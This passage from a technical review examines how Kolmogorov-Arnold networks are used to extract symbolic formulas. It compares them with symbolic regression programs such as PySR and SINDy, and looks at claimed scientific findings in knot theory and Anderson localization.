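To get a formula from a trained KAN, users replace each learned curve with an expression of the form c·f(ax + b) + d, where f is a known function such as sine. They can choose f by looking at the curve's plot or ask the software to suggest candidates. The software then searches a grid of values for a and b, refines the grid several times, and finds c and d by linear regression. Once every curve has been replaced, only the constants are left to train.

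Liu and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a hypothetical user, Alice, who has data from exp(sin(πx) + y²) but doesn't know the formula. She starts with a [2, 5, 1] network. After training with the penalties, four of the five hidden nodes contribute almost nothing, and pruning leaves a [2, 1, 1] network. Its three curves look like a sine, a parabola and an exponential. Alice fixes them as such and retrains the twelve constants. The error drops to the limit of the computer's precision, which tells her that she has chosen the right functions, and the software prints

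1.0·e^(1.0y² + 1.0·sin(3.14x))

Alice gets such a clear signal only because her data contain no noise and the functions she needs are in the library. With noisy measurements, the error would stop falling at about the noise level, both for the right formula and for any good approximation to it.

### Several names for one curve

Training shows the shape of a curve only over the range of its inputs, and different functions can look alike there. The best-fitting parabola captures 99.8% of the variation in eˣ between −1 and 1, and 99.99% between −0.5 and 0.5. But at x = 3, eˣ is 20.1, while the parabola fitted between −1 and 1 gives 9.1. Some candidates, such as sine and cosine, can't be told apart on any range, because cos x = sin(x + π/2) and the constant b can supply the shift.

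Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026) point out in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* that when candidate functions fit almost equally well, the choice between them can depend on small errors in the spline or on the starting point of the search for constants. The KAN software can break ties in favour of simpler functions, but someone has to assign each function a complexity score by hand. Sovrano and colleagues turned this option off because the scores could favour a simple but wrong function.

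They also object to naming each curve separately, because a function that closely matches one curve can still make the network's output inaccurate. The [2, 2, 1] multiplication network from the first section computes 0.3 × 0.2 as 0.125 − 0.065 = 0.06. If the function chosen for the first term gives a value 4% too high, the product is about 8% too high. A wrong name early in the process can also force later curves to compensate, and they may then get wrong names too.

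The outcome can therefore vary greatly between runs. Sovrano and colleagues extracted formulas from KANs trained on ten of the Feynman physics equations. On one equation, the squared error across three runs that differed only in random seed averaged 1,310, with a standard deviation of 2,210.

The network's shape, too, depends on how much error the user accepts. For Jacobi's elliptic functions, Liu and colleagues report that a [2, 2, 1] KAN is enough for an error below 0.01, but the most accurate pruned KAN has the shape [2, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1]. The formula can also depend on which functions the user allows in the library. In one of their physics examples, a different choice of functions gave a completely different formula.

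### Several networks for one function

Even with perfect data and perfect naming, the answer need not be unique. The three multiplication networks from the first section all give 0.06 for x = 0.3 and y = 0.2:

| Shape | Hidden nodes | Output | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 2, 1] | x + y and x − y | ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4 | 0.0625 − 0.0025 = 0.06 |
| [2, 2, 1] | x + y and x² + y² | ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2 | 0.125 − 0.065 = 0.06 |
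| [2, 1, 1], positive inputs only | log x + log y | exp(log x + log y) | exp(−2.813) = 0.06 |

A computer algebra program can simplify all three formulas to xy if the constants are exact. With fitted constants such as 0.249 and 0.251, the terms don't cancel, and the formula stays long.

As with the two-layer KANs discussed earlier, rescaling the hidden values leaves the output unchanged, as does adding 5 to one curve entering a node and subtracting 5 from another. These changes do little harm to the final formula because the constants a, b, c and d absorb them, but they can interfere with the shrinking step. Making the entering curves smaller lowers the size penalty without simplifying the network, and if all of those curves fall below 0.01, pruning deletes the node even if the output depends heavily on it.

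### The smallest network is not always the clearest

In relativity, two velocities u and v along the same line, measured as fractions of the speed of light, combine to (u + v)/(1 + uv). Liu and colleagues built a KAN for this formula by hand, with shape [2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1]. Two layers multiply u by v, one takes the reciprocal of 1 + uv, and two multiply the result by u + v. Training and pruning produced a [2, 2, 1] network with almost the same error, 0.0012 compared with 0.0011.

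They explain the smaller network with an identity that physicists use:

(u + v)/(1 + uv) = tanh(artanh u + artanh v)

Here artanh is the inverse of tanh. The paper mistakenly prints arctan, with which the formula gives 0.73 for u = v = 0.5 instead of the correct 0.8. The correct identity needs only one hidden node, so the pruned network still had one more than necessary.

Physicists call artanh u the rapidity, and Liu and colleagues suggest that someone who had never heard of rapidity could discover it from a KAN. That is possible, but they would have to recognise artanh from its plot and work out why it matters. The hand-built network is much larger, but anyone who knows the textbook formula can follow it. Liu and colleagues found that pruned KANs were usually smaller than the ones they built by hand, and acknowledge that this compactness can make interpretation harder.

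### Testing each name in the whole network

Sovrano and colleagues propose choosing each function by its effect on the final output. Their greedy method starts with the most important unnamed curve and tests each candidate function in turn. For each test, it replaces the curve with the candidate, trains the whole network for 100 steps, records the error and restores the network. It then keeps the candidate with the lowest error and moves on to the next curve. With a library of 25 functions, this takes 2,500 training steps per curve, whereas each ordinary stage of training in their experiments takes 200.

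They tested the method on the ten Feynman equations, using networks with multiplication nodes. They varied the width from 5 to 100, the penalty strength from 0.0001 to 0.1, and the number of pruning rounds from one to five. They also compared spline KANs with FastKAN, which uses Gaussians. The median squared errors of the extracted formulas on five of the equations were:

| Equation | Splines, each curve alone | Gaussians, each curve alone | Splines, whole network | Gaussians, whole network |
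|---|---|---|---|---|
| I.12.1 | 9.49 | 1.03 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
| I.13.4 | 69.4 | 9.59 | 0.64 | 1.02 |
| I.9.18 (gravity) | 0.099 | 0.0011 | 0.00025 | 0.00034 |
| I.34.1 | 0.019 | 0.086 | 0.0027 | 0.0021 |
| II.34.29a | 0.00022 | 0.000031 | 0.00067 | 0.00049 |

Testing in the whole network gave the lowest median error on seven of the ten equations, and on six of those it was significantly better than naming each spline separately. Gaussians with separate naming did best on the other three, although the differences on one of them were not significant. On the equation where separate naming had averaged an error of 1,310 over three seeds, the greedy method averaged 0.74, with a standard deviation of 0.39.

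Gated Matching Pursuit, a version that needs less computation, puts all 25 functions on every edge from the start. Each edge outputs a weighted average of them, and training gradually concentrates the weight on a few. The program then cuts each list to five functions and uses the greedy method to choose among them. With the standard settings, this version produced no usable result on two equations and only one successful run on each of two others. Sovrano and colleagues suspect that pruning removed good candidates before the weights had settled. Gated Matching Pursuit did not have the lowest median error on any equation.

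The greedy method addresses the problem of errors that combine and makes the results much less sensitive to seeds and settings. But those results are prediction errors, and Sovrano and colleagues did not count how many formulas were correct. They note that "correct" is hard to define when different functions can agree over the range of the data. They also did not give the methods equal computing time, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training. The method still matches functions to whatever curves training has produced, so it can't be used to choose between the three multiplication networks.

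### Named functions during training

Sometimes a learned curve doesn't match any familiar function. In *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (2026), Bagrow and Bongard trained a network to fit sin(x)/x, for x between 1 and 15, as the product of two learned curves. A standard KAN fitted it accurately from five random starts, but none of the ten curves was close to a sine or a reciprocal. Multiplying one curve by some function and dividing the other by it leaves the product unchanged, so the data alone can't determine the two curves.

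Bagrow and Bongard therefore include named functions in the network from the beginning. In their softly symbolified KAN (S2KAN), an edge function is a sum of terms from a dictionary, such as x², log x and a few sine waves, plus an ordinary spline. Each term has a gate that training can open or close. The training objective is

½·log(MSE) + β·k·log(n)/(2n)

where MSE is the mean squared error, n is the number of data points, β sets the strength of the penalty and k is the expected cost of the open terms. A named function costs 1 and a spline costs 15, because it has 15 parameters. With 800 data points and β = 1, a named function is worth keeping if it reduces the mean squared error by about 0.8%, while a spline has to reduce it by about 12%.

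On sin(x)/x, S2KAN found the sine and the reciprocal. When Bagrow and Bongard removed 1/x from the dictionary, in three of five runs one curve was still a sine and the other was a spline almost identical to 1/x. The remaining two runs were accurate but used more complicated curves.

They also tested S2KAN on four sets of real measurements. To measure how easily the curves could be named, they counted the active curves that a single function (a line, a parabola or a sine) could match with an error of at most 1% of the curve's standard deviation. The medians over 30 runs were:

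| Task | Error, KAN | Error, S2KAN | Parameters, KAN | Parameters, S2KAN | Curves matched, KAN | Curves matched, S2KAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise from a wing section | 2.05 dB | 2.02 dB | 450 | 104 | 10.5% | 22.4% |
| Strength of concrete | 4.90 MPa | 5.27 MPa | 6,720 | 76 | 0% | 77.8% |
| Output of a power plant | 4.41 MW | 4.19 MW | 375 | 37 | 0% | 35.5% |
| Superconductor temperature | 18.8 K | 19.5 K | 450 | 61 | 0% | 19.4% |

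S2KAN was about as accurate with far fewer parameters, and its curves were much easier to name. The comparison somewhat favours S2KAN, because its training dictionary contained the functions used for the test. But a version with gated splines and no named functions had fewer matching curves on all four tasks, so closing unneeded splines alone did not produce the improvement. A version without splines had about as many matching curves as the full S2KAN, but was less accurate on the wing and superconductor data.

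The S2KANs' predictions were also more plausible. Concrete normally gets stronger with age, but the standard KANs predicted a drop in strength of more than 1 MPa at some point for 63.5% of recipes, compared with 8.8% for the S2KANs. On the wing data, the S2KANs reproduced the measured fall in noise at higher frequencies in 94.6% of cases, compared with 70.1% for the standard KANs. They also predicted temperatures below absolute zero for fewer superconductors (2.65%, compared with 5.10%). The two kinds of network had different training objectives, so the named functions may not explain all of the improvement.

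A readable curve can still suggest the wrong explanation. In one model of concrete strength, the largest part of the predicted gain came from a formula that combined the logarithm of age with two waves. The waves match the curve's shape between day 3 and day 365, but concrete doesn't get stronger and weaker in cycles, and Bagrow and Bongard warn that the formula may fail outside that range. The typical concrete model also kept 61 active curves, and they acknowledge that the complete formula can be too long to read even if every curve has a name.

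On ten standard test formulas, each with three network shapes, the standard KAN's typical error was at most 1% of the target's standard deviation in 29 of 30 cases, and S2KAN's was in 23. Two of the formulas needed a logarithm or a square root, and neither function was in the dictionary. For these two formulas, sums of at most two functions matched 78–100% of S2KAN's curves in the larger networks, compared with 6–17% of the standard KAN's. Most of S2KAN's curves were therefore easy to write down, even though the dictionary lacked a function that the true formula needed.

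Too strong a preference for short formulas can also remove the chaos from a model of a chaotic system. Bagrow and Bongard trained networks on a chaotic model of three species, in which small differences between starting points grow at a rate of 0.0081. With β = 1, S2KAN used 88 parameters instead of the KAN's 405, but the typical growth rate fell to about zero, so the chaos was lost. With β = 0.1, it used 178 parameters and the rate was 0.0066, about the same as the standard KAN's. On another chaotic system, the Ikeda map, S2KAN with β = 1 cut the parameters from 720 to 288 and the error by more than three quarters. It kept the right growth rate, although one of ten networks settled into the wrong long-term behaviour.

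S2KAN largely removes the problem of learned curves that match no named function, and its penalty provides a basis for choosing between representations. That choice still depends on the dictionary, though, and functions that look alike over the range of the data remain hard to tell apart.

### One function per node

*Symbolic-KAN* (Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues, 2026) leaves out splines altogether. Each node takes a weighted sum of all its inputs, as in an MLP, and then applies a function from a library. At the start of training, each node has several weighted sums and a mixture of functions for each. Training gradually narrows these to one sum and one function, and a final round adjusts the constants. This avoids the errors of a separate naming step. But because each node weights its inputs, the network is closer to an MLP whose activation functions are selected during training than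 to the original KAN.

On x², the network kept one node with x and one with x², and its relative error was 0.001%. On sin(3x)/(1 + x²) + 0.4·cos(5x), it ended up with sines, a cosine, x² and 1/(1 + x²), and its error was 0.8%. These are the right kinds of function, but a list of them doesn't show that the network combined them correctly.

For the Van der Pol oscillator, Faroughi and colleagues supplied the form of the equations, and the network only had to estimate three constants while fitting the motion, so it did not discover the equation. The estimates were good. Two were within 0.1% of the true values, and the third, whose true value was 0.01, came out as 0.0099 from a short observation period and 0.0093 from a longer one.

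They also solved two differential equations and compared the results with a Chebyshev KAN and an MLP. The first describes diffusion with a chemical reaction, and its exact solution is sin³(6x). The second is Laplace's equation, with the solution sin(πx)·sinh(πy):

| Problem | Symbolic-KAN error | Chebyshev KAN error | MLP error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction–diffusion, x from −2 to 2 | 0.059% | 0.083% | 15% |
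| Reaction–diffusion, x from −4 to 4 | 0.94% | 20.7% | 21.5% |
| Laplace | 0.11% | 0.88% | 0.27% |

On Laplace's equation, the network's functions were mostly sines, cosines and their hyperbolic counterparts, all of which were in the library. On the reaction–diffusion problem, the functions changed with the range. The first layer had three squares, two exponentials and a cosine between −2 and 2, but three sines, a cosine and two straight lines between −4 and 4. Faroughi and colleagues see the change on the wider range as progress towards the true form of the solution. But the network for the narrower range, which had fewer sines and cosines, was about 16 times more accurate on its own range, so a low error did not show that a network had found the right functions.

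Both networks also used 24 nodes, because Faroughi and colleagues turned off the removal of unneeded nodes for this problem. The exact solution equals (3·sin(6x) − sin(18x))/4, which needs only two nodes.

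## Do KANs find formulas better than symbolic regression programs?

Symbolic regression programs search directly for a formula that fits the data, so a scientist who wants a formula doesn't have to extract one from a network. Researchers had been developing these programs for decades before KANs appeared.

### How the programs search

Many of these programs use genetic programming, which John Koza proposed in the early 1990s. They store each formula as a tree. For example, the tree for x·sin(y) + 2 has a plus sign at the top, with one branch for x·sin(y) and another for 2. It has six nodes. The program starts with many random trees, keeps those that fit the data best, and makes new ones by changing nodes or swapping branches. PySR, written by Miles Cranmer, repeatedly evolves its formulas, simplifies them and adjusts their constants. It also keeps several populations on separate "islands"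 (Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, *Call for Action*, 2025).

AI Feynman, by Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark, breaks a problem into smaller ones. (Tegmark later co-wrote the KAN paper.) It first trains a neural network on the data, so that it can estimate the output at points nobody measured. If adding the same amount to x₁ and x₂ never changes the output, the formula depends on them only through x₁ − x₂, and the program can replace two inputs with one. Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez (2025), in *KAN-SR*, describe a similar test for sums. Let x̄ and ȳ be the average inputs. If

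f(x, y) = f(x, ȳ) + f(x̄, y) − f(x̄, ȳ)

at every point, then f is a function of x plus a function of y, and the program can look for each one separately. A version with multiplication and division detects products.

SINDy, short for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, looks for equations that describe how a system changes over time. The user supplies a list of possible terms, and the program estimates the rates of change from the data and solves

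Ẋ = Θ(X)Ξ

Here Ẋ holds the rates of change, Θ(X) holds the value of every listed term at every moment, and Ξ holds the unknown coefficients. The program finds the coefficients by least squares, sets the small ones to zero, and repeats the fit with the terms that remain. Take the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos:

dx/dt = 10(y − x), dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y, dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

With three variables there are ten terms up to degree two, so SINDy has to estimate 30 coefficients, of which only seven should be nonzero. SINDy can't find a term that is missing from the list. Howard, Brunton and colleagues (2026) point out in *SINDy-KANs* that this is a particular problem for functions inside other functions, such as cos(x² + y), because few users would think of listing them. Steven Brunton is one of SINDy's inventors.

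### How to judge a formula

When researchers generate data from a known formula, they can count how often a program recovers that formula. They also measure the accuracy of the formula the program finds, usually as R² on new data, and its length, usually as the number of nodes in its expression tree.

SRBench is the standard benchmark for symbolic regression. Its first version, from 2021, compared 14 programs. According to *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025), it had 130 problems with a known formula and 122 without one. Most of the known formulas came from Feynman's lectures. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) reports the criticisms that combined scores hid important differences between programs and that the benchmark drew its inputs evenly from fixed ranges, unlike most real measurements.

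Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark as SRBench 2.0 and ran each of 25 programs 30 times on each of 24 datasets. Each program had up to six hours to tune its settings and one hour for the final search. No program was best on every dataset.

Half of the datasets come from physics and astronomy, and only one program recovered one of the underlying laws, Henrietta Leavitt's relation between the brightness of certain stars and their pulsation period. A formula can fit Kepler's data on six planets accurately and still be wrong. Under his law, a planet's year grows as the 3/2 power of its distance from the Sun. The formula closest to the law in size and accuracy was 1.98·tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78, where a is the rescaled distance. Its R² was 1.00 to two decimals, but tanh levels off, so the formula predicts that all very distant planets have years of nearly the same length.

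### The case for KANs

Liu and colleagues agree that symbolic regression would be a reasonable choice for Alice's problem in the previous section, but they call the programs "brittle and hard to debug" because they either succeed or fail, with no useful intermediate results to inspect. A KAN changes its curves gradually, so the user can inspect the plots and correct it before it is finished. It can also fit a function that isn't in the library, such as a Bessel function.

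The complaint that symbolic regression programs either succeed or fail doesn't apply to many current ones. Of the 25 programs in Aldeia and colleagues' list, eight return more than one formula. Five of these return a Pareto front, a series of formulas in which each longer one is also more accurate. A user can see which terms appear first and decide how much complexity the extra accuracy is worth.

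A KAN's partial results can also be misleading. In *KANDy*, Slote, Fish and Bollt (2026) trained a [4, 4, 4, 3] KAN on the Hopf map, which sends points on a sphere in four dimensions to points on an ordinary sphere. Sines and cosines matched several of the network's curves with an R² of up to 0.999, but the complete formula came out as three constants. The network hadn't learned the map, so the close matches weren't evidence of progress toward a correct formula.

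Users can steer the other programs too. With SINDy they can choose the terms and impose known symmetries, and with PySR they can add inputs such as x². A KAN adds the chance to work on one curve at a time. But the user has to manage a series of training and pruning steps, as Howard and colleagues note. The result therefore depends partly on the user's skill, which makes a fair comparison with an automatic program difficult.

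Liu and colleagues' point about unnamed functions holds up better. When a symbolic regression program lacks the right function, it may return something accurate but useless. In *Symbolic Regression with Multimodal Large Language Models and Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, Harvey, Ruehle and colleagues (2025) gave data from e^(−10x²)·sin(2x) to Mathematica's FindFormula program, which returned a degree-19 polynomial. A spline isn't a formula either, but its plot shows a wave that dies away, which an expert might recognise.

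Harvey and colleagues replace the expert with a language model that proposes a formula from the plot. A second program fits the constants, and the model then tries to improve on earlier proposals. With GPT-4o, the method found the exact formula for 13 of 20 random one-input functions, while FindFormula found 8. A full run took about ten minutes and cost about 50 cents. For functions of several inputs, they train a KAN and apply the method to each edge. They don't expect the method to outperform the best existing programs, and the 20-function test didn't include a KAN or PySR.

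### Recovering known formulas

Few studies have tested a KAN and a dedicated symbolic regression program on the same problems. SRBench 2.0 doesn't include a KAN. Bagrow and Bongard's test on ten standard formulas compared S2KAN only with an ordinary KAN.

The broadest comparison is Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez's test of their own program, KAN-SR. They used 120 formulas from a revised Feynman collection, in which the inputs have realistic ranges and can span many orders of magnitude. A second version of each problem adds irrelevant inputs that a program should ignore. The table gives the percentage of formulas recovered by KAN-SR and two of its eight rivals:

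| Problems | KAN-SR | PySR | AI Feynman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (30) | 93.3 | 60.0 | 30.0 |
| Medium (40) | 60.0 | 30.0 | 2.5 |
| Hard (50) | 12.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Easy, with irrelevant inputs | 86.7 | 20.0 | 0 |
| Medium, with irrelevant inputs | 55.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Hard, with irrelevant inputs | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |

In total, KAN-SR recovered 58 of the 120 formulas and PySR 32. With irrelevant inputs, KAN-SR still recovered 53, but PySR only 8.

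These differences are large, but KAN-SR is much more than a KAN. It can start with a brute-force search through simple products and fractions, and it uses AI Feynman's tests to split up the problem. It then fits single-layer networks whose units either add or multiply their curves, and if that fails, it can try again with the logarithm of the output. Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez switched off deeper KANs for the whole benchmark. AI Feynman did far worse with the same tests for structure, so those tests alone can't explain KAN-SR's results. But the paper doesn't report how many formulas each step solved, so the learned curves may explain only part of the differences.

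The comparison also has gaps. The rivals' scores come from an earlier study by Yoshitomo Matsubara and colleagues, whereas Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez adjusted KAN-SR's preference for simple functions during their own experiments. They give no running times. They tested only KAN-SR with noise, so it is unknown whether noise would have reduced PySR's recovery rate more or less. When the noise was a tenth of the typical size of the output, KAN-SR recovered 53% of the easy formulas, 25% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones.

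KAN-SR's limits show in a second experiment, on a simulated fermentation. The true growth rate of the biomass X, which feeds on a substrate S, is

dX/dt = 30.87·X·S / ((X + 121.87)(S + 105.4))

and KAN-SR found

dX/dt = 0.25·X·S / (S + 103.51)

The second formula leaves out the way a large biomass slows its own growth. The substrate in these simulations could support a biomass of only about 7, so the missing factor changed the growth rate by at most about 5%. The recovered equations reproduced the concentrations closely, but they would fail in a tank with much more biomass.

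Another comparison used the masses of eight related particles, including the proton and neutron. The Gell-Mann-Okubo formula relates these masses to two quantum numbers, isospin I and hypercharge Y. In *Discovering the Gell-Mann-Okubo Formula with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026), a KAN given I and Y had an error of 1.10 MeV (a unit of particle mass), compared with 3.18 MeV for PySR. When PySR also received I², Y² and I(I + 1) as inputs, its error fell to 0.75 MeV, lower than the KAN's, but the formula it found was not the Gell-Mann-Okubo formula.

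The KAN's formula had the right terms, Y, I(I + 1) and Y². But the known formula fixes the ratio of the Y² coefficient to the I(I + 1) coefficient at −0.25, and the KAN's ratio was −0.44. The eight particles have only four different combinations of I and Y, and the KAN's formula and PySR's more accurate one each have four fitted constants, so a small error is weak evidence for either formula. The KAN's formula is preferable because physicists already know what its terms mean.

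None of these tests shows how KANs compare with other programs on problems with many relevant inputs. Howard and colleagues cite a study of reservoir water temperatures in which adding inputs made a KAN's formula more accurate but also more deeply nested and harder to interpret. They also cite work on energy systems by Nataly Panczyk and colleagues to support the claim that even a complicated KAN formula is easier to read than an MLP's weights, though matching the readability of a PySR formula would be a much harder standard to meet.

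### Equations of motion

For systems that change over time, several groups have combined KANs with SINDy. Howard and colleagues' SINDy-KAN runs a small sparse regression on every edge function during training, so each curve becomes a short sum of listed terms. Stacking the layers then produces functions inside functions. On cos(x² + y), it found

0.9999·cos(1.0000x² + 0.9999y)

while the original KAN software returned a sine without the x² term. On the Lorenz system, with two multiplication nodes, it found all seven coefficients almost exactly. Most of their examples took less than a few minutes on a laptop. The paper compares the results with the original KAN software but doesn't report a direct test against SINDy, and it leaves robustness to noise largely to future work.

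KANDy, by Slote and colleagues, instead removes the hidden layers. The user supplies a list of terms, including products such as xy, and the network learns one curve for each term and adds the curves together. It is like SINDy with a curve in place of each coefficient, so the equation can depend on a term nonlinearly without the user specifying how.

KANDy's results depend heavily on the list of inputs it is given. It learned the Hopf map almost perfectly, but its inputs already included the products that make up the map. On the Lorenz system, it found the right terms but got some coefficients wrong, such as −0.7 instead of −1 for y in the second equation. It also added small constants that don't belong.

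Slote and colleagues tested KANDy against other methods on the inviscid Burgers equation, u_t = −u·u_x (the subscripts mark rates of change in time and space), whose solutions develop sudden jumps. KANDy found −1.084·u·u_x − 0.026. Ordinary least squares found nearly the same main coefficient, −1.083, plus four unwanted terms with coefficients of at most 0.082. SINDy's kind of cut-off, set at 0.1, would have removed all four. PDE-FIND, a version of SINDy for equations of this kind, returned the completely wrong 12.272·u_x, but its method of estimating spatial derivatives works badly at jumps, while KANDy used one designed for them.

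Slote and Fish's follow-up, *Higher-Order Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Dynamics* (2026), provides better evidence that free curves are useful. The sine-Gordon equation, u_tt = u_xx − sin(u), contains a sine that a list of polynomials can't express over a full period. Their network learned the whole sine curve without having the function in a list. They also compared it with a noise-resistant form of SINDy that had sin(u) in its list. At noise levels up to 7.5%, the network chose the right terms in every run, while the SINDy method added a wrong one. The SINDy method still estimated the coefficients more accurately.

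On the Korteweg–de Vries equation, which describes waves in shallow water, the better method depended on the noise. The true coefficient of u·u_x is −6. With 1% noise, PDE-FIND estimated −5.9 and the KAN −4.2. With 10% noise, PDE-FIND estimated −0.7 and the KAN −2.6, which was closer but still far off.

How well a method handles poor data depends partly on how it estimates derivatives. Slote and Fish tested this on a chaotic system with very few measurements per swing, using a KAN layer trained on denser data to estimate the derivatives. Ordinary sparse regression on those estimates recovered all four terms of the equation to within 1%. A second KAN layer found the same terms, but one of its coefficients varied by up to 14% between runs. In this test, the KAN was useful for estimating the derivatives, but sparse regression was more reliable at turning them into an equation.

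## What have KANs discovered in science?

Most tests of formula extraction use known laws because the answers are easy to check. A discovery requires something new, such as a compact formula that fits some data or, better, a law that other researchers later confirm. The first of Liu and colleagues' two scientific examples comes from knot theory.

### The signature of a knot

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space. Two knots are the same if bending and stretching can turn one into the other. To tell knots apart, mathematicians calculate invariants, which are quantities that don't change when a knot is bent or stretched. One of them, the signature, is always an even whole number. Others come from geometry. For a large class called hyperbolic knots, the space around the knot has a natural curved geometry, so the volume of that space is also an invariant.

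Two geometric invariants describe a tube around the knot. The tube's surface is flat in this geometry, and cutting it open gives a parallelogram. The longitudinal translation λ, a positive number, gives the side that runs along the knot. The meridional translation μ, a complex number with real part μ_r and imaginary part μ_i, gives the side that runs around the tube.

In a project led by the AI company DeepMind, Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, used machine learning to look for links between invariants. It pointed them to an unexpected relationship between the signature σ and μ_r. They then defined a new quantity, the natural slope:

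slope = λμ_r/(μ_r² + μ_i²)

The slope measures how far the parallelogram is from being a rectangle, and it is usually close to 2σ. For the knot 12a52, λ = 27.72 and μ = −1.284 + 0.515i, so the slope is −18.6, while 2σ is −16.

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes what happened next. The mathematicians conjectured a simple relation between signature, slope and volume, tested it on specially constructed knots, and found that it failed for some of them. Davies and colleagues then proved a corrected version:

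|2σ − slope| < c·vol/inj³

In this law, which was new and proven, vol is the volume of the space around the knot, inj is that space's injectivity radius (a measure of how narrow it gets), and c is the same constant for all hyperbolic knots.

### What the KAN added

Liu and colleagues trained a [17, 1, 14] KAN to predict a knot's signature from 17 other invariants, with one output for each of 14 possible values. It had about 200 parameters and was right for 81.6% of test knots, while DeepMind's MLP had about 300,000 parameters and reached 78%. Soon after the preprint appeared, Humphrey Shi's lab at Georgia Tech found that an MLP with 60 parameters could reach 80%, and Liu and colleagues added this to their paper. DeepMind's MLP was therefore far larger than the task required, so the difference in size is not evidence that KANs are more efficient.

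The KAN did make it easy to see which inputs mattered. Its diagram showed that the signature depended mostly on μ_r and slightly on μ_i and λ, whereas the DeepMind team had needed a separate attribution method to find these three. A [3, 1, 14] KAN with only these inputs still reached 78.2% accuracy. But a network with one hidden node is nearly additive, so an ordinary additive model might have identified the same inputs.

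Liu and colleagues thought their ranking of the inputs differed from DeepMind's, which they describe as putting μ_i first. In Liu and colleagues' tests, μ_r alone gave 65.0% accuracy and μ_i alone gave 43.8%. But Davies and colleagues, who did the DeepMind work, also name μ_r as the quantity that led them to the slope, so the KAN's ranking agrees with their account.

Liu and colleagues then extracted formulas for the signature from several small KANs:

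| Source of the formula | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Natural slope, found by people | 83.1% |
| [3, 1] KAN | 62.6% |
| [3, 1, 1] KAN | 71.9% |
| [3, 2, 1] KAN | 84.0% |
| [3, 2, 1] KAN, refitted as a ratio of polynomials | 82.8% |
| One [3, 1] KAN divided by another | 77.8% |

The slope cannot be written as a single curve applied to a sum of one-variable curves, so the first two KANs could only approximate it. The [3, 2, 1] KAN was slightly more accurate than the slope, and its formula matches the slope with an R² of 0.997. But that formula nests a sine, a tangent, an arctangent and several exponentials, and nobody would recognise the slope in it.

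To get something simpler, Liu and colleagues assumed that the answer was a ratio of two polynomials. After dividing top and bottom by 4.76, the result is

λμ_r/(1.27μ_r² + 0.74μ_i² + 0.65μ_i)

This is close to the slope, apart from the extra μ_i term and the unequal weights on the squares. But Liu and colleagues already knew that the human formula was a ratio, and a user without that knowledge would have had no particular reason to try one.

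The last formula in the table is a new compact fit. Liu and colleagues trained one KAN for the numerator of a fraction and another for the denominator. Neither network used μ_i, so the resulting formula needs only μ_r and λ, but it is less accurate than the slope and has no known geometric meaning.

### Searching for relations without a target

The DeepMind team had to choose in advance which invariant to predict, and chose the signature. The 18 invariants can be divided into inputs and outputs in more than 260,000 ways, so Liu and colleagues looked for a method that treats all the invariants alike.

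Liu and colleagues made fake knots by shuffling the values of each invariant separately among real knots, then trained an [18, 1, 1] KAN to tell real from fake. They fixed the last curve as a narrow bell centred on zero, so the network could classify a knot as real only if the outputs of the 18 first-layer curves added up to almost zero. A successful network therefore amounts to an equation between invariants. They trained 200 of these networks, using 100 random seeds at each of two penalty strengths, and found three relations.

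One of the three relations linked the signature, μ_r and λ. Another was a known connection between the injectivity radius and the length of a short closed path in the space around the knot. The third was V = μ_rλ, where V is the volume of the region inside the tube. Liu and colleagues write that this is true by definition, but the formula can't be correct as printed, because it gives a negative volume, −35.6, for the knot 12a52. The volume is half the area of the parallelogram, which is λμ_i, so the correct relation is V = λμ_i/2. This gives 7.1 for the same knot. Liu and colleagues probably confused the real and imaginary parts of μ.

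The method found real relations without being given a target, but mathematicians already knew all of them, and Liu and colleagues concede that they found nothing new. Their co-author Yixuan Wang puts "new" in quotation marks when he describes the relations in his 2026 thesis, *Singularity Formation*.

The search was also limited to equations that set a sum of one-variable functions to zero. Taking logarithms puts products in this form, but many other relations do not fit it. Liu and colleagues suggest that deeper KANs could find more relations, though their diagrams would be harder to read.

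### Where electrons stop moving

Disorder in a material can trap its electrons, an effect called Anderson localization. A mobility edge is the energy that separates trapped states from states that spread through the whole material.

Liu and colleagues simulated three one-dimensional models of such materials and trained KANs to classify each state as trapped or spread out. The formula for the mobility edge describes the boundary between the two classes. Theorists had already derived exact formulas for all three models, so the experiments tested whether KANs could rediscover them. The paper's hypothetical user is again Alice, now a new PhD student.

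In the simplest model, Alice assumes that the edge has the form λ = h(E), where E is the energy and λ now stands for the strength of the disorder. She fixes the curve for λ as a straight line, so the KAN only has to learn h. It does so accurately, but this only requires fitting one spline.

In the next model, the disorder has an additional parameter, α. Alice restricts the KAN's curves to lines and parabolas because the trained curves look like them. The true mobility edge is

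αE + 2λ − 2 = 0

and the extracted formula, with 99.0% accuracy, is

1.52E² + 21.06αE + 0.66E + 3.55α² + 0.91α + 45.13λ − 54.45 = 0

Dividing by 21.06 makes them easier to compare:

αE + 2.14λ − 2.59 + 0.07E² + 0.03E + 0.17α² + 0.04α = 0

The largest terms are the right ones. The KAN had to build the product αE out of squares, which probably explains the leftover E² and α². Liu and colleagues suggest that Alice could drop the small terms and round the rest to small integers. But 2.59 rounds to 3, not to the correct value of 2. When α is 0, the true edge is at λ = 1, but the rounded formula puts it at 1.5. The high accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, because most states are probably far enough from the boundary to be classified correctly.

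Logistic regression, a simpler model, could have produced the same kind of formula, since the extracted boundary is a quadratic polynomial and logistic regression can fit one directly if its inputs include squares and products. Liu and colleagues don't report a comparison with logistic regression. The KAN's advantage is that Alice could look at the curves before deciding that lines and parabolas would be enough.

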